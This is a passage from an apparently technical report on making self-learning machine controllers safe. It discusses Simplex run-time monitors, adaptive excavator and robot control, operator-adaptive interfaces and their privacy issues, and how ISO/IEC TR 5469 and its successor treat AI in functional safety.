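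A machine may also have to experiment to find out what has changed. In another of the project's examples, a ship has to zigzag to collect data on how it now moves, which is safe only with enough clearance around it. Larsen and colleagues put the word "guarantee" in quotation marks because wrong sensor data would make the whole process unreliable. Their article sets out a plan and has no results yet to show whether it works.

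### A run-time monitor with a fallback controller

A designer can check each of a controller's commands just before the machine carries it out, instead of approving the whole controller. The Simplex architecture does this with three parts. A high-performance controller does the work but may be too complex to verify. A simpler fallback controller performs less well, but engineers have verified it. A run-time monitor decides which of the two controls the machine. Ionescu (2021) explains in *Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Safe, Real-Time Robot Path Planning* that only the fallback and the monitor need certification.

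Suppose a learned controller moves the excavator's bucket near a wall, and the fallback brings the bucket to a halt. Several times a second, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. It measures the bucket's distance from the wall and its speed.
2. It calculates the highest speed v that the bucket could reach if the controller's next command took effect.
3. It calculates how much room the fallback would need to stop the bucket from that speed.
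4. If there is enough room, it passes the command on. Otherwise, it rejects the command and hands control to the fallback.

The room needed is

d = vT + v² / (2b)

where T is the time before braking takes effect and b is the weakest deceleration the engineers expect. At 4 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the bucket needs 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 metres.

At the start, the fallback can stop the bucket in time. The monitor passes only commands that keep this true, so it is still true at every later check. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the learned controller works. The main difficulty with self-learning systems was that changes made the evidence out of date, but here the controller can change every night and the evidence still applies.

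But the argument has other conditions:

- The machine starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe.
- The fallback works from every state in which the monitor might call on it, including with a full bucket on a slope. If the deceleration there is only 4 m/s², the bucket needs 2.4 metres instead of 1.4.
- The engineers know the largest possible measurement error and add it to the distance.
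- The monitor checks often enough that the machine cannot use up the margin between two checks.
- The monitor, the fallback and the switch between the controllers are independent of the learned controller.

In the original Simplex design, once the system switches to the fallback, it stays there until someone restarts or upgrades it. This protects against a controller that keeps producing bad commands, but reduces performance.

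Diemert and Weber would count the learned controller as Type 0 here, because its adaptations can no longer cause a collision with the wall. The monitor does not protect against other hazards, such as the excavator tipping over or the bucket hitting a person, so the engineers have to address those separately.

### Tests on a robot arm and a fighter aircraft

Ionescu adapted Simplex for a robot arm that has to move around a worker's hand. Software draws a box around the hand, and a neural network chooses a curved path over or beside the box. The curve has the equation

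|x/a|ⁿ + |y/b|ⁿ = 1

where a is half the distance between the start and the target. The network chooses the height b and the exponent n, which makes the curve rounder or squarer. To check the path, the monitor inserts the corners of the box into the left-hand side. If the result is below 1, the corner is inside the curve and the path goes around it. For example, with a = 50, b = 40 and n = 2, a corner at x = 30 and y = 30 gives 0.92 and passes. A corner at the same x with y = 35 gives 1.13 and fails.

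Ionescu trained the network on 10,000 cases solved by an accurate but slow program. In each round of simulated tests, the robot made 60 movements and recalculated its path 100 times per movement. When a path failed the check, the robot used one from a simpler algorithm. The failed cases went into the training data for the next version of the network. Unlike the original Simplex design, this one returned to the network as soon as the network produced an acceptable path.

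When the robot avoided the obstacle vertically, the first version of the network failed the check in 8.31% of cases (about 500 of 6,000), and the sixth failed in 0.46% (about 28). The second and third versions failed on some obstacles that the first had handled. When the robot moved around the obstacle horizontally, the failure rate was lowest in the fifth version, at 2.69%, and rose in the sixth. Ionescu suggests keeping the previous version as a backup in case a new one performs worse.

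These percentages measure how often the robot needed the fallback. They are not accident rates, because the robot did not follow the rejected paths. With learning, planning took about a twentieth of the time that the simple algorithm needed by itself, and the movements were smoother.

All these results come from simulation. A trial with a real arm at the Vienna University of Technology showed that the method was feasible, but Ionescu limited the arm to 25 centimetres per second for safety and used a hand-tracking program of only average precision. The check covers only the path of the tool, so in the simulation a separate routine checked points along the whole arm 33 times a second and halted the robot if one of them entered the box.

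NASA tested adaptation in a piloted aircraft, a modified F-15 fighter, in the 2000s. A conventional controller calculated how to move the control surfaces, and a neural network learned corrections during the flight. The ordinary flight controls remained available as a fallback. Engineers simulated damage by using software to freeze one of the stabilators, the movable surfaces at the tail. Pilots flew in formation with and without the network. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes, who analysed the flights for NASA, reported in 2007 that the network generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch. In roll, however, the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response amplify each other.

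A monitor that checks one command at a time could miss this problem, since every command in an oscillation may be within its limits. The monitor would have to track the aircraft's motion over several seconds, or the pilot would have to recognise the oscillation and switch off the adaptation. The pilot of X-15-3 apparently forgot to switch it off. The F-15 tests were also less demanding of the fallback than real damage would be, because the frozen stabilator was only simulated and switching to the ordinary controls could restore an undamaged aircraft.

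### Learning layers on hydraulic machines

Hydraulic machines are hard to control accurately because their response depends on the load, the ground and wear, and varies even between machines of the same type. This makes learning attractive, but the learning software can be limited to correcting the command from a fixed physical model. AIT's *Smart hydraulic excavator* (2026) describes such a design, which the Austrian research institute developed with Bosch and Bosch Rexroth. The physical model supplies most of the command and keeps behaviour stable and predictable, while a learning model continuously corrects the remaining error.

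On a 12-tonne excavator, the learning model reduced deviations from the intended movement by up to 60% when levelling flat ground and by up to 70% on slopes. The remaining errors were a few centimetres. AIT measured accuracy, not the dependability of a safety function. A designer could make the safety argument easier by limiting the correction:

valve command = physical model + correction, with the correction between −5 and +5 percentage points

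If the physical model calculates a valve opening of 40%, the learning model can change it only to between 35% and 45%. Engineers can test these extremes before delivery, including rapid changes between them, and treat the learning layer as Type I. A tighter limit makes testing easier but leaves less room to compensate for a heavy load or a worn pump.

Canales, Nan and colleagues (2026) used no physical model in *Precision at Speed*. Their 11.5-tonne excavator learned to control its arm from scratch, starting with two minutes of random movements. After 40 minutes, its bucket stayed within a centimetre of the intended path on average. After an hour, it followed long paths at up to 1.8 metres per second with an average error of 0.7 centimetres and a maximum of 4 centimetres.

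The software could use only half the range of valve commands in the first round of learning, and it gained another tenth of the full range each round until it had all of it in the sixth. A fixed rule blocked commands that would push a joint beyond its permitted position. The model changed only between rounds of ten movements, which would let engineers test each version. These limits help to protect the machine, but not a person standing in the path of the arm. Canales and colleagues leave collision avoidance and explicit safety constraints to future work. Until that work is done, the excavator needs an independent protective stop or an empty site.

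Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, use a frozen component as the main controller and an adaptive one as the fallback. Their machine is a 6,000 kg wheeled robot with electric motors and a hydraulic drive. They recorded a million pairs of motor commands and wheel speeds for each side, and trained neural networks to calculate the command for a desired speed. A monitor compares the actual speed with the desired one. The permitted error, in metres per second, is

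0.02 × e^(−0.35t) + 0.02

where t is the time in seconds. The limit therefore starts at 0.04 and soon shrinks to about 0.02. If the error reaches it, the monitor switches permanently to the fallback, which keeps adjusting one internal number for each side of the machine. The fallback is less accurate, but Heydari Shahna and Mattila prove that it remains stable if disturbances stay within what the motors can counteract. If the error exceeds a second, wider limit, the machine shuts down.

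In one test, a deliberate 15% increase in the motor commands disturbed the machine after 82 seconds. The error exceeded the first limit, the fallback took over, and the machine kept following its S-shaped path. Here, as in the X-15 simulation by Dydek and colleagues, the adaptive part has a proof of stability, while the frozen networks do not.

However, the monitor of Heydari Shahna and Mattila checks only whether the wheels turn at the desired speed. If the machine drives towards a worker at that speed, the monitor detects nothing wrong. Such a monitor also shuts the machine down whenever the error crosses the limit, whether or not the situation is dangerous, as Heydari Shahna (2025) notes in *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization*, the thesis that includes this work. Heydari Shahna adds that the methods need further work before they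 reach the level required for industrial certification.

### When a monitor is not enough

A fallback is useful only if it can reach a safe state. Halting is usually safe for an excavator, but if it is lowering a concrete pipe into a trench, a sudden halt could swing the pipe into the people guiding it. The fallback would have to slow the arm gently, hold the pipe steady and perhaps lower it to the ground, which is much harder to verify than closing a valve. Linz pointed out that the fallback for a car in moving traffic needs much of the ability to drive.

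Engineers may also be unable to specify the limit. The distance between a bucket and a wall is easy to define, but for Fraunhofer's bus they would have to define when a pedestrian is paying enough attention for the bus to creep forward. Even someone looking at the bus may step in front of it. A strict limit would leave the bus stuck in the crowd, and a loose one would let it move when that is unsafe. Learning the limit from examples doesn't help, because the monitor would then need the same kind of evidence as the component it checks.

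Even a perfectly specified limit fails if the monitor receives wrong information, as Ertle's hazard rules do when the object recogniser is wrong. In Ionescu's design, the network plans a path around the box, and the monitor checks the path against the same box. If the hand tracker draws the box 20 centimetres to the left of the hand, the network may plan a path straight through the hand, and the monitor will accept it. If the tracker misplaces the box this badly once in 10,000 movements, the robot will take an unsafe path up to once in 10,000 movements for this reason, however rarely the network makes a planning error.

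A monitor with its own, simpler sensor avoids this problem. A plain distance sensor would be enough for the excavator's protective stop, but it would also halt the machine for heaps of sand, and the designers might be tempted to let the learned camera system overrule it in those cases. The stop would then depend on the camera system again, so the camera system would need the same safety level as the stop.

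## Adapting a machine to its individual operator

Software that adapts to its operator seems to avoid most of these difficulties, because nobody relies on it for protection. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) suggested it as a use for self-learning software. This fits rule 17 of its report, under which systems should adapt more to how humans communicate, so that drivers don't have to do all the adapting. But the commission's example of a system already in use adapts the vehicle dynamics, which changes how the car moves.

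The commission gives no details, so suppose the software adapts the accelerator. A half-pressed pedal normally accelerates the car at 2 m/s², but the software has learned that the owner likes a livelier response and has raised this to 3 m/s². Two seconds after pulling away, the car has travelled 6 metres instead of 4. The owner expects this, but a friend who borrows the car does not, and could hit a pedestrian 5 metres ahead when pulling out of a parking space.

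The adaptation has reduced the friend's chance of correcting a mistake in time, even though the brakes still work and no safety function has been disabled. Engineers would score this as lower controllability, so other functions might need a higher safety level. An adaptation can therefore affect safety without changing any safety function. Even adapting a display can affect safety if it makes a hazard harder to notice.

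### How the machine and the operator adapt to each other

Operators differ enough to make adaptation attractive. *Intuitive interaction flow* (2024), which describes an experiment with excavator operators, puts the time to reach expert level at five to ten years. A joystick response that suits an expert may be too fast for a beginner.

Most systems that adapt to an operator go through a loop like this:

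1. Recognise the task, because levelling ground and loading a truck call for different movements.
2. Measure the operator's control inputs and errors, and in some systems also gaze, heart rate or facial expression.
3. Estimate a profile, such as a skill score or a probability that the operator is tired. The profile usually starts with default values and becomes more personal with use.
4. Change the screen layout, the information on it, the level of assistance or the control response.
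5. Measure again, because the operator will have reacted to the change.

A crane experiment by Tervo and Koivo, in *Adaptation of the Human-Machine Interface to the Human Skill and Dynamic Characteristics* (2014), shows the loop in a simple form. Operators of a simulated crane had to move a trolley 1.5 metres and stop its load from swinging. The software measured how far the trolley overshot the target and converted the average overshoot into a skill score. It then adjusted the gain, meaning how strongly the crane responded to the controls, by three rules:

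- If the score was low and the gain was not already low, reduce the gain.
- If the score was low, the gain was not already high and the operator was using the full range of the controls, raise the gain.
- If the score was high, leave the gain alone.

The size of the change followed from

new gain = old gain × (1 + 0.12 × s)

where s lies between −1 (reduce) and 1 (raise). One round could therefore change the gain by at most 12%, and doubling it would take at least seven rounds. Fixed minimum and maximum values limited the result.

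Four people took part in the experiment, from a beginner to a very experienced operator. Their gains settled and their performance became fairly constant. But all four knew its purpose, and nobody used a fixed gain for comparison. Practice might explain part of the result, and a well-chosen fixed gain might have worked just as well.

The fifth step of the loop is the hardest to get right. Suppose an excavator operator wants half speed and pushes the lever halfway. If the software raises the gain by 20%, the operator learns to push it only about 42% of the way. If the software then treats these smaller movements as a sign of caution and lowers the gain, the operator pushes further again, and the cycle can keep repeating. Tervo and Koivo therefore use each calculated setting only to choose the direction of the change, and they let the operator complete several trials before the next one.

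They also suggest basing the maximum step size on the smallest change a person can notice. This protects the operator from sudden changes, but small steps add up, and ten steps of 3% raise the gain by 34%. An operator who was in the cab throughout will have adjusted gradually, but the next operator encounters the whole change at once.

### Experiments with adaptive assistance

*Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer trial in which a robot adapted its help to the operator's emotional state. Thirty people remotely controlled two robot arms for tasks such as putting test tubes into a rack. Ten people worked without help. For another ten, the geometry of the task determined when the robot helped. For the last ten, software estimated their state from face video, heart signals and arm movements, and triggered help after one second of continuous signs of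 frustration, stress, fatigue or sadness. The robot then moved one arm towards the target by itself while the person kept control of the other.

| | No help | Help triggered by the task | Help triggered by the person's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "productive" states (focused or happy) | 56.7% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Share of negative states | 13.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Average completion of the hardest task | 53% | 57% | 40% |
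| Mental workload in the first task (0 to 10) | 4.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Feeling of overall control (0 to 10) | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

The participants labelled their own states while watching recordings of their work. Those whose help was triggered by their state felt most in control but completed the least of the hardest task. With ten people per group, this difference could be due to chance, but the trial offers no evidence that adapting to the person's state improved their work.

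The software also recognised the participants' states with only 25.9% accuracy. Liang and colleagues note that people were focused most of the time, so a program that always output "focused" would probably have been right more than half the time. Participants who received help often overlooked the on-screen messages announcing it, which led to minor conflicts over control when the robot started to move.

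Other experiments are more favourable, but their results conflict. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk et al., 2023) reviews 14 empirical studies, mostly about cars and aircraft. Overall performance tended to be better when the machine decided how much to automate. Operators trusted the system more and understood the situation better when they decided themselves, but they could ask for help too late. Too many adjustments disrupted their work.

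Saghafian and colleagues point out that most research on the effects of automation covers normal operation and little covers breakdowns. This is a serious gap for a safety argument, because an operator's grasp of the situation matters most when something has failed. In *Bridging the Gap*, Huttner, Tews and colleagues review adaptive cockpit displays and find that researchers have relied mainly on laboratory tests. They call for field studies lasting months or years.

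For industrial control rooms, Öberg (2026), in *When Interfaces Adapt*, a master's thesis, proposes six principles for displays that use generative AI:

- Keep the layout stable and adapt only within fixed areas of the screen.
- Reserve colour and visual emphasis for deviations, alarms and critical states.
- Leave alarm lists where they are, and add likely causes and possible actions.
- Gather relevant information from different sources and carry it over from shift to shift.
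- Adapt less when time is short or the system is uncertain.
- Explain each adaptation and let the operator override it.

The principles come from published research and interviews with eight people. Only one of them had worked as an operator and another had led operators, both in the paper industry, although the thesis is mainly about oil and gas and its abstract describes all eight as operators. The others were mostly designers and managers. Öberg evaluated the principles by showing three of them to six interface designers and giving them ten minutes to sketch a display. The designers found the principles clear, which supports the wording but does not show that operators would make fewer mistakes with such a display.

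The case for a stable layout is still convincing. The paper-industry operator had learned where everything was on the screen and expected changes to slow the search for faults. Öberg wants displays to adapt to the state of the process more than to individual preferences, because they must stay predictable across operators and shifts. This counts against the ethics commission's suggestion wherever several people share a machine. A private car with one regular driver is a better candidate for individual adaptation.

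### How a convenience becomes safety-critical

The excavator's operator adaptation has no SIL in the running example. It can still contribute to an accident in at least four ways.

An adaptive display may hide an alarm. If the software arranges the screen by how often the operator uses each item, it will feature the fuel gauge, which the operator checks twenty times a day, and move the rear camera failure warning, which appears once a year, to a submenu. Frequency of use is a reasonable guide to convenience, but the most important warnings are often the rarest. The operator could then reverse with a frozen camera image, even though the protective stop's software has not changed.

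A change of operator can be dangerous even if the profile suited the previous operator. Suppose the morning operator likes a fast response, and the software has raised the joystick gain to 130%. The afternoon operator moves the joystick as he usually would to swing the bucket 2 metres, but it travels 2.6 metres. If a worker is standing 2.5 metres away, the bucket will hit them unless the protective stop acts in time. Loading each operator's profile from a key card would help, but only if operators never leave their card in the machine during a break.

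The operator's profile may also be wrong. Suppose an operator is tired 10% of the time, and the software detects 80% of the tired periods but also flags 20% of the alert ones. In 1,000 periods, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 180, so more than two thirds of its warnings are false. If the software responds to these warnings by making the joystick sluggish, the operator will usually be alert when this happens, and may be in the middle of an evasive movement.

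Finally, good assistance can make operators less attentive. In *Assistenzsysteme & KI* ("Assistance systems and AI"), a talk for machine-safety specialists, Zilz (2025) describes forklift drivers who rely on sensors to detect people and so drive faster and take tighter corners. Press operators with protective systems moved their hands in and out of the danger zone faster and checked it less. Zilz takes these examples from other studies and gives no sample sizes, so they illustrate a possible effect but give little indication of its extent. Zilz also cites research in which systems that intervened increased risk-taking more than systems that only warned.

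An assistant that detects people near the machine improves safety less if the operator pays less attention. Suppose an operator notices 90 of 100 people who walk close to the machine. If an assistant also detects 90%, independently of the operator, the two together miss one person instead of ten. If the operator starts to rely on the assistant and notices only 50, they miss five. If the operator stops looking altogether, the assistant misses ten, and the machine is no safer than it was without the assistant.

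Experiments suggest that whether assistance helps people learn depends on how it works. In *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), drivers who felt corrective forces throughout training ended up no more skilled than drivers who taught themselves, while those whose assistance gradually faded did better. But *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (2019) found that people who had practised with safety assistance kept their skill after it was removed. In one of its test environments, nobody who began without assistance succeeded at the task in those first trials.

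Assistance can also suit different skill levels without a personal profile. The controller in *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction* (2019) followed the same rule for everyone, and its designers had not tailored it to beginners or experts. It still tended to intervene less with more skilled users, because their actions needed correction less often. Engineers can test such a rule before delivery, and with no personal profiles, it cannot apply the wrong one when the operator changes.

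### Which features of the excavator should adapt

To sort the excavator's features, engineers can assume that an adaptation has chosen its worst possible value, at the worst moment, for an operator who does not expect it. Two questions then decide how to treat it:

1. Could this value change how the machine moves, hide a hazard or make a control harder to use? If not, the feature can stay outside the safety functions, provided that its software cannot interfere with them.
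2. If it could, does the best value really depend on the operator, and can engineers set fixed limits within which every value and every transition is safe for any trained operator? If both are true, the feature may adapt within those limits. Otherwise, it should not adapt.

| Feature | Worst case | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Seat heating, radio, fuel-saving tips while parked | Discomfort or a useless tip | Outside the safety functions |
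| Joystick gain | The bucket moves further than expected | Fixed limits |
| How gradually the arm slows down | The arm runs on after the operator releases the lever | Fixed limits |
| Strength of digging assistance | The operator and the software work against each other | Fixed limits |
| Timing of advisory warnings | A warning comes too late | Fixed limits: earlier than the default, never later |
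| Position of alarms and camera images | The operator misses a hazard | No adaptation |
| Direction in which each lever moves the arm | The operator swings the bucket towards a person | No adaptation |
| Distance at which the protective stop acts | The bucket hits someone | No adaptation |

The protective stop should not be adapted to the individual operator. The right distance for triggering it depends on how fast people walk and how quickly the arm can brake, not on the operator's skill, because even an expert cannot react to people hidden from view.

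For the joystick, Juston, Gisi and colleagues (2025), in *APECS*, show what fixed limits could look like. Their neural network adjusts an operator's commands under four conditions:

- The command never exceeds the machine's normal range.
- A lever at rest produces no command, and any other position produces one.
- The machine always moves in the direction in which the operator pushes.
- A small movement of the lever causes only a small change in the command.

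The first three follow from the structure of the calculation:

command = p × lever position, limited to the range from −1 to 1

The network chooses only p, which is always positive, so it cannot reverse a movement or start one by itself. The fourth condition sets a maximum slope L:

|change in command| ≤ L × |change in lever position|

If L is 1.2, moving the lever by 10% of its range can change the command by at most 12 percentage points.

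This limit compares two lever positions at the same moment. The network also uses sensor data and the current error, so the same lever position could produce a different command a second later. An excavator would need another limit on how quickly p may change. In simulation, Juston and colleagues' system performed 4.5% better than the operator alone and 9% better than a network without the conditions. But the "operator" was a program they had tuned to steer badly, and the network did all its learning before use. The conditions are more useful than the performance figures, because engineers could apply them to a self-learning controller too.

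Warnings can adapt in a similar way. Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, let users teach a remotely controlled robot how early and how strongly its control device should push back near an obstacle. After a session, the user replays the recording and marks the preferred force at a few moments. The software then finds the settings k₁ and k₂ that best reproduce these preferences. For a robot heading straight for a wall at a constant speed v, their formula implies that the force begins at a distance of

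d = (k₂ / k₁) × v

At 1 metre per second, settings of 1 and 2 produce a warning 2 metres from the wall, while settings of 4 and 4 produce a warning 1 metre from it.

The user's command always controls the robot, so a badly learned setting cannot steer it into the wall. But the setting can leave the user with too little time to react, especially if someone else trained it. Zhang and Tron showed that the learned forces matched users' preferences more closely, but people may prefer warnings that come too late, so the excavator should only be able to make its warnings earlier than the default.

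### Cognition-aware safety systems

In *Sustainability Through Cognition Aware Safety Systems*, Mangler, Diwold and colleagues (2021) propose adapting machines to a worker's skill, stress and attention. They argue that certified safety settings are rigid. A distracted worker who steps into the invisible zone around a robot triggers a stop, which can waste material and hours of production. Their software would look for delays, erratic timing and gradual drift in each person's work. It could then slow the machine, widen the safety distance, issue instructions more slowly or project extra information onto the workbench before a stop becomes necessary.

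Safety distances and speeds would then vary with the worker, but only as far as the functional safety requirements permit. The certified stop would stay in force whatever the adaptive layer does. On the excavator, the adaptive layer might slow the arm when someone comes within 5 metres, or 6 metres if the operator seems tired, while the certified stop still acts at 3 metres. If someone walked towards the machine at 1.5 metres per second, the arm would slow 1.3 seconds before the stop, or 2 seconds before if the operator seemed tired. If the software misjudges the operator, the site loses some working time, but the certified stop still protects people near the machine.

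This is a sensible use of an uncertain profile, and fewer needless stops would also give workers less reason to disable the protective system. One risk is that workers come to rely on the early reaction and pay less attention. Another is that the software might learn to favour interventions that keep people away from the sensors but not from the danger, because the plan is to judge interventions by the number of safety violations and the time needed to resume production.

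One of the three scenarios that Mangler and colleagues describe is much harder to defend. An electronics company tests devices at up to 6,000 volts under a protective housing. Fitting and removing the housing each take an estimated quarter of the time per device. The proposal is to do without the housing so that workers could exchange some devices while others are under test. Visual guidance, tailored to each worker's stress and experience, would keep them from touching the wrong device.

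Under the proposal, keeping a safe distance is still a functional safety requirement. If a certified sensor cuts the voltage whenever a hand comes too close, the guidance only prevents interruptions. But if the guidance itself keeps the hand away, it is a safety function that depends on an estimate of the operator's stress. It would also replace protective equipment with information for the user, although European product law requires protective equipment to be considered first.

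The work is a position paper and reports no trial. A more radical version that gave experts smaller certified distances than beginners would be hard to justify, because experience does not shorten an arm's braking time or increase skin's resistance to 6,000 volts.

### The personal data in an operator profile

A profile that can recognise fatigue may also reveal illness, slowing reactions or declining skill. Liang and colleagues recorded face video and heart signals and measured breathing by radar. Mangler and colleagues prefer data that the machines already collect, partly because wearable sensors raise privacy concerns. However, their system has to identify the worker at every machine at all times, and they suggest that cameras could do this by reading codes on mandatory badges.

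The ethics commission warned that analysing how someone drives produces data that companies could use for purposes unrelated to the car. It would accept this only if drivers keep control of their data and consent voluntarily, which requires serious alternatives. It also wants new vehicles to collect only data relevant to safety until the driver switches on further collection.

If adapting to the operator does not affect safety, the software should start collecting data only after the driver agrees. A manufacturer that collects data from the start on the grounds that they are critical to safety would struggle to argue that the function is not safety-relevant and that self-learning software may therefore use the data.

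Consent is more difficult at work. The commission leaves the decision to "vehicle keepers and vehicle users", who are often the same person in a private car. On a building site, the keeper is the construction company and the user is its employee. The company may want to use the skill scores to decide whom to promote, and an operator who refuses to be profiled may fear losing their job.

Manufacturers can reduce the conflict by storing less data. At ten readings a second, an eight-hour shift produces 288,000 readings for each direction of lever movement, but the joystick adaptation needs only one stored number, the gain. The machine could calculate the gain in the cab, save it on the operator's key card and delete the readings. Huttner and colleagues describe a framework in which users decide how precise their shared information is, so an operator might share that they are "experienced" without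 revealing a score.

Deleting everything would make accidents harder to investigate, because nobody could tell whether the operator's command or the learned gain made the bucket swing too far. Investigators could find out from a log of the gain and when it changed, without a record of the operator's health.

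## What current standards and laws allow

A manufacturer that sells an excavator with a learned joystick gain needs assessors and authorities to accept it. Their rules have changed considerably since Linz repeated the ethics commission's restriction in 2020. As of late 2026, frozen components may perform safety functions in several industries, although manufacturers must supply much of the safety argument themselves. The rules for self-learning systems are much stricter. The main international guidance keeps them out of safety functions, while European and American law allows some changes after delivery if the manufacturer has defined them in advance.

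### The classes and usage levels of TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, is the most detailed general text on AI in functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. As a technical report, it contains guidance, not requirements, but Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts also use such guidance to find out how the profession thinks things should be done.

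TR 5469 sorts AI in two ways. The technology class describes how far engineers can show that a component is safe:

- Class I: Developers can build and review the component under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: Existing standards cover only part of the work, but developers can identify additional methods that supply the rest.
- Class III: Existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows a set of methods that would make up the difference.

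The class depends largely on whether people can understand what the component has learned. A simple formula whose two parameters an engineer chose by hand is class I. A learned model is also class I if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters after training, as with the decision tree in the die-casting plant. A deep neural network is usually class II or III. One product can contain components of different classes, because the ordinary program libraries that run a neural network are class I even if the network is not.

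The usage level describes what the AI does. The examples in the table apply the levels to the excavator.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Excavator example | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | A network detects people and triggers the stop | No |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network diagnoses a dirty sensor | No |
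| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool writes part of the stop's program | No |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool helps to design a status display in the safety system | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A planner keeps the bucket away from people, so the stop acts less often | No |
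| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A display adapts its colours in a separate partition | Yes |

For class I, developers can apply the existing standards at every level. For class II at levels A1 to C, they need to derive additional requirements from the later chapters of TR 5469. For class III at these levels, no suitable methods are known. At level D, the class does not matter, because safety depends on the separation and not on the AI. A frozen neural network can therefore perform a safety function if it qualifies for class II, but a self-learning one is limited to level D.

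Level C is stricter than it may look because it covers indirect effects on a safety function. TR 5469's example is a change in the demand rate, which is how often the function is triggered. Suppose an excavator's protective stop fails on one demand in 10,000, and ordinary work triggers it five times a day. Over 250 working days a year, that makes 1,250 demands, so the stop fails about once in eight years. If the software learns to make the joystick more responsive, and the bucket then comes too close to people twenty times a day, the same stop fails about once in two years.

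An adaptive joystick is therefore level C, and so is software that slows the arm before the certified stop has to act. The notes to the classification table allow both to learn only during development. The German ethics commission had suggested adaptation to the operator as a suitable use for self-learning systems, but TR 5469 would allow this only where the adaptation does not affect how often a safety function has to act.

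The notes prohibit more than their reasons justify. They rule out learning in use for class I as well, although a single gain that can move only between two tested limits does not raise the problems of a network with millions of parameters. However, the passage on automation advises engineers only to consider learning systems "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C, and the table is labelled as an example. A manufacturer with good evidence for every value of the gain could therefore argue for an exception.

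### The evidence for a frozen class II component

TR 5469 divides a learned component into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data, and producing outputs. For each stage, developers choose the properties they want, such as robustness, and then the methods that can demonstrate them. They derive criteria for accepting the component from these methods. They set the thresholds themselves and have to justify each one in the overall safety case.

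The test data have to pass four checks, which start from the hazard analysis. Suppose the analysts have identified someone kneeling behind the excavator as a dangerous situation:

1. The data contain this situation.
2. They cover its reasonable variations, such as dusk, rain, different clothing and a person half hidden by a heap of soil.
3. They are numerous and diverse enough. By the formula for failure-free tests, ruling out a miss rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent images without a miss.
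4. The result stays the same when an image changes in a way that a human would consider irrelevant, such as a slight shift in brightness.

Even with good data, training may not produce the intended behaviour. Engineers can usually add protection against one hazard to ordinary software and test it separately, but training a neural network on new images of kneeling people can also change how it responds to people carrying planks. Developers therefore have to repeat the tests for other hazards after each round of training, which is hard to do if the network learns overnight on a building site.

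Another reason TR 5469 gives against learning in use is that a model can lose its ability to handle rare, critical situations. Drift also affects frozen components, so TR 5469 recommends ways to detect it and advises engineers to plan the update procedure from the earliest stages of design.

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a British guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, allows a machine to collect data during operation and engineers to analyse them. But it considers learning that takes effect during operation to be inconsistent with conventional functional safety standards, because such learning skips the impact analysis and revalidation that a software change requires.

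The guide also recommends an order of preference for AI in general. Developers should apply existing standards where they can. Where they cannot, they should find equivalent principles and justify them. If that fails, they should keep the AI out of safety functions. This third option resembles the ethics commission's restriction, but the Institution of Engineering and Technology uses it as a last resort for any AI that lacks a sufficient safety argument, whether or not the AI is frozen.

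### The objections of Ladkin and KAN

Peter Bernard Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, objects that TR 5469 does not fit adaptive control, one of the first safety-related uses of neural networks. His examples include the F-15 in which a neural network learned corrections during flight. The architecture he criticises divides an AI system into a model, which stores knowledge, and an algorithm, which queries the model and turns the answers into a prediction. Because the algorithm is ordinary software, engineers can check it under existing standards.

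The network on the F-15 was part of the controller. It helped produce commands for the control surfaces rather than predictions, and a wrong command could cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that engineers cannot treat such a controller as the harmless, conventional part of an AI system, and that TR 5469 therefore leaves the safety of adaptive control unresolved.

Ladkin's quotations differ from the published text and apparently come from a draft. The published version instead separates a model, such as the structure of a neural network, from its parameters, which contain what it has learned. This division fits a neural controller as well as an image classifier, so part of Ladkin's objection no longer applies, but the rest is still sound. TR 5469 acknowledges in a note that its diagram of the three stages leaves out feedback loops, in which a system's output changes what it measures next.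 The gains of the X-15-3 rose in such a loop when they should have fallen.

KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, which two researchers at the German social accident insurance's safety institute wrote while TR 5469 was still a draft, criticises both ways of sorting AI. The usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is. A network that stops a small conveyor belt and one that stops an excavator are both level A1, even though the first might prevent a bruise and the second a death. The SIL already expresses this risk, which answers the objection fairly well. But the published table does not combine the two scales, so a developer cannot use it to work out how much more evidence SIL 3 needs than SIL 1.

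The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the technology class depends on whether existing standards can deal with a component, but those standards hardly mention AI, which is why TR 5469 was written. If a committee added a method for neural networks to IEC 61508, a network could move from class II to class I without changing. KAN proposes basing the classes on features of the technology instead, such as its complexity. This would be an improvement for self-learning systems, because a system that learns one number could then face different rules from one that learns a million.

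### The successor, TS 22440

ISO and IEC are turning the guidance into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 contains the requirements, and the German standards body DIN still lists it as a project on its page *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 contains examples of application, and the comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

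The specification covers the same three uses as TR 5469:

- AI that is part of a safety function,
- conventional safety functions that protect people from a machine controlled by AI,
- AI that helps engineers to develop safety functions.

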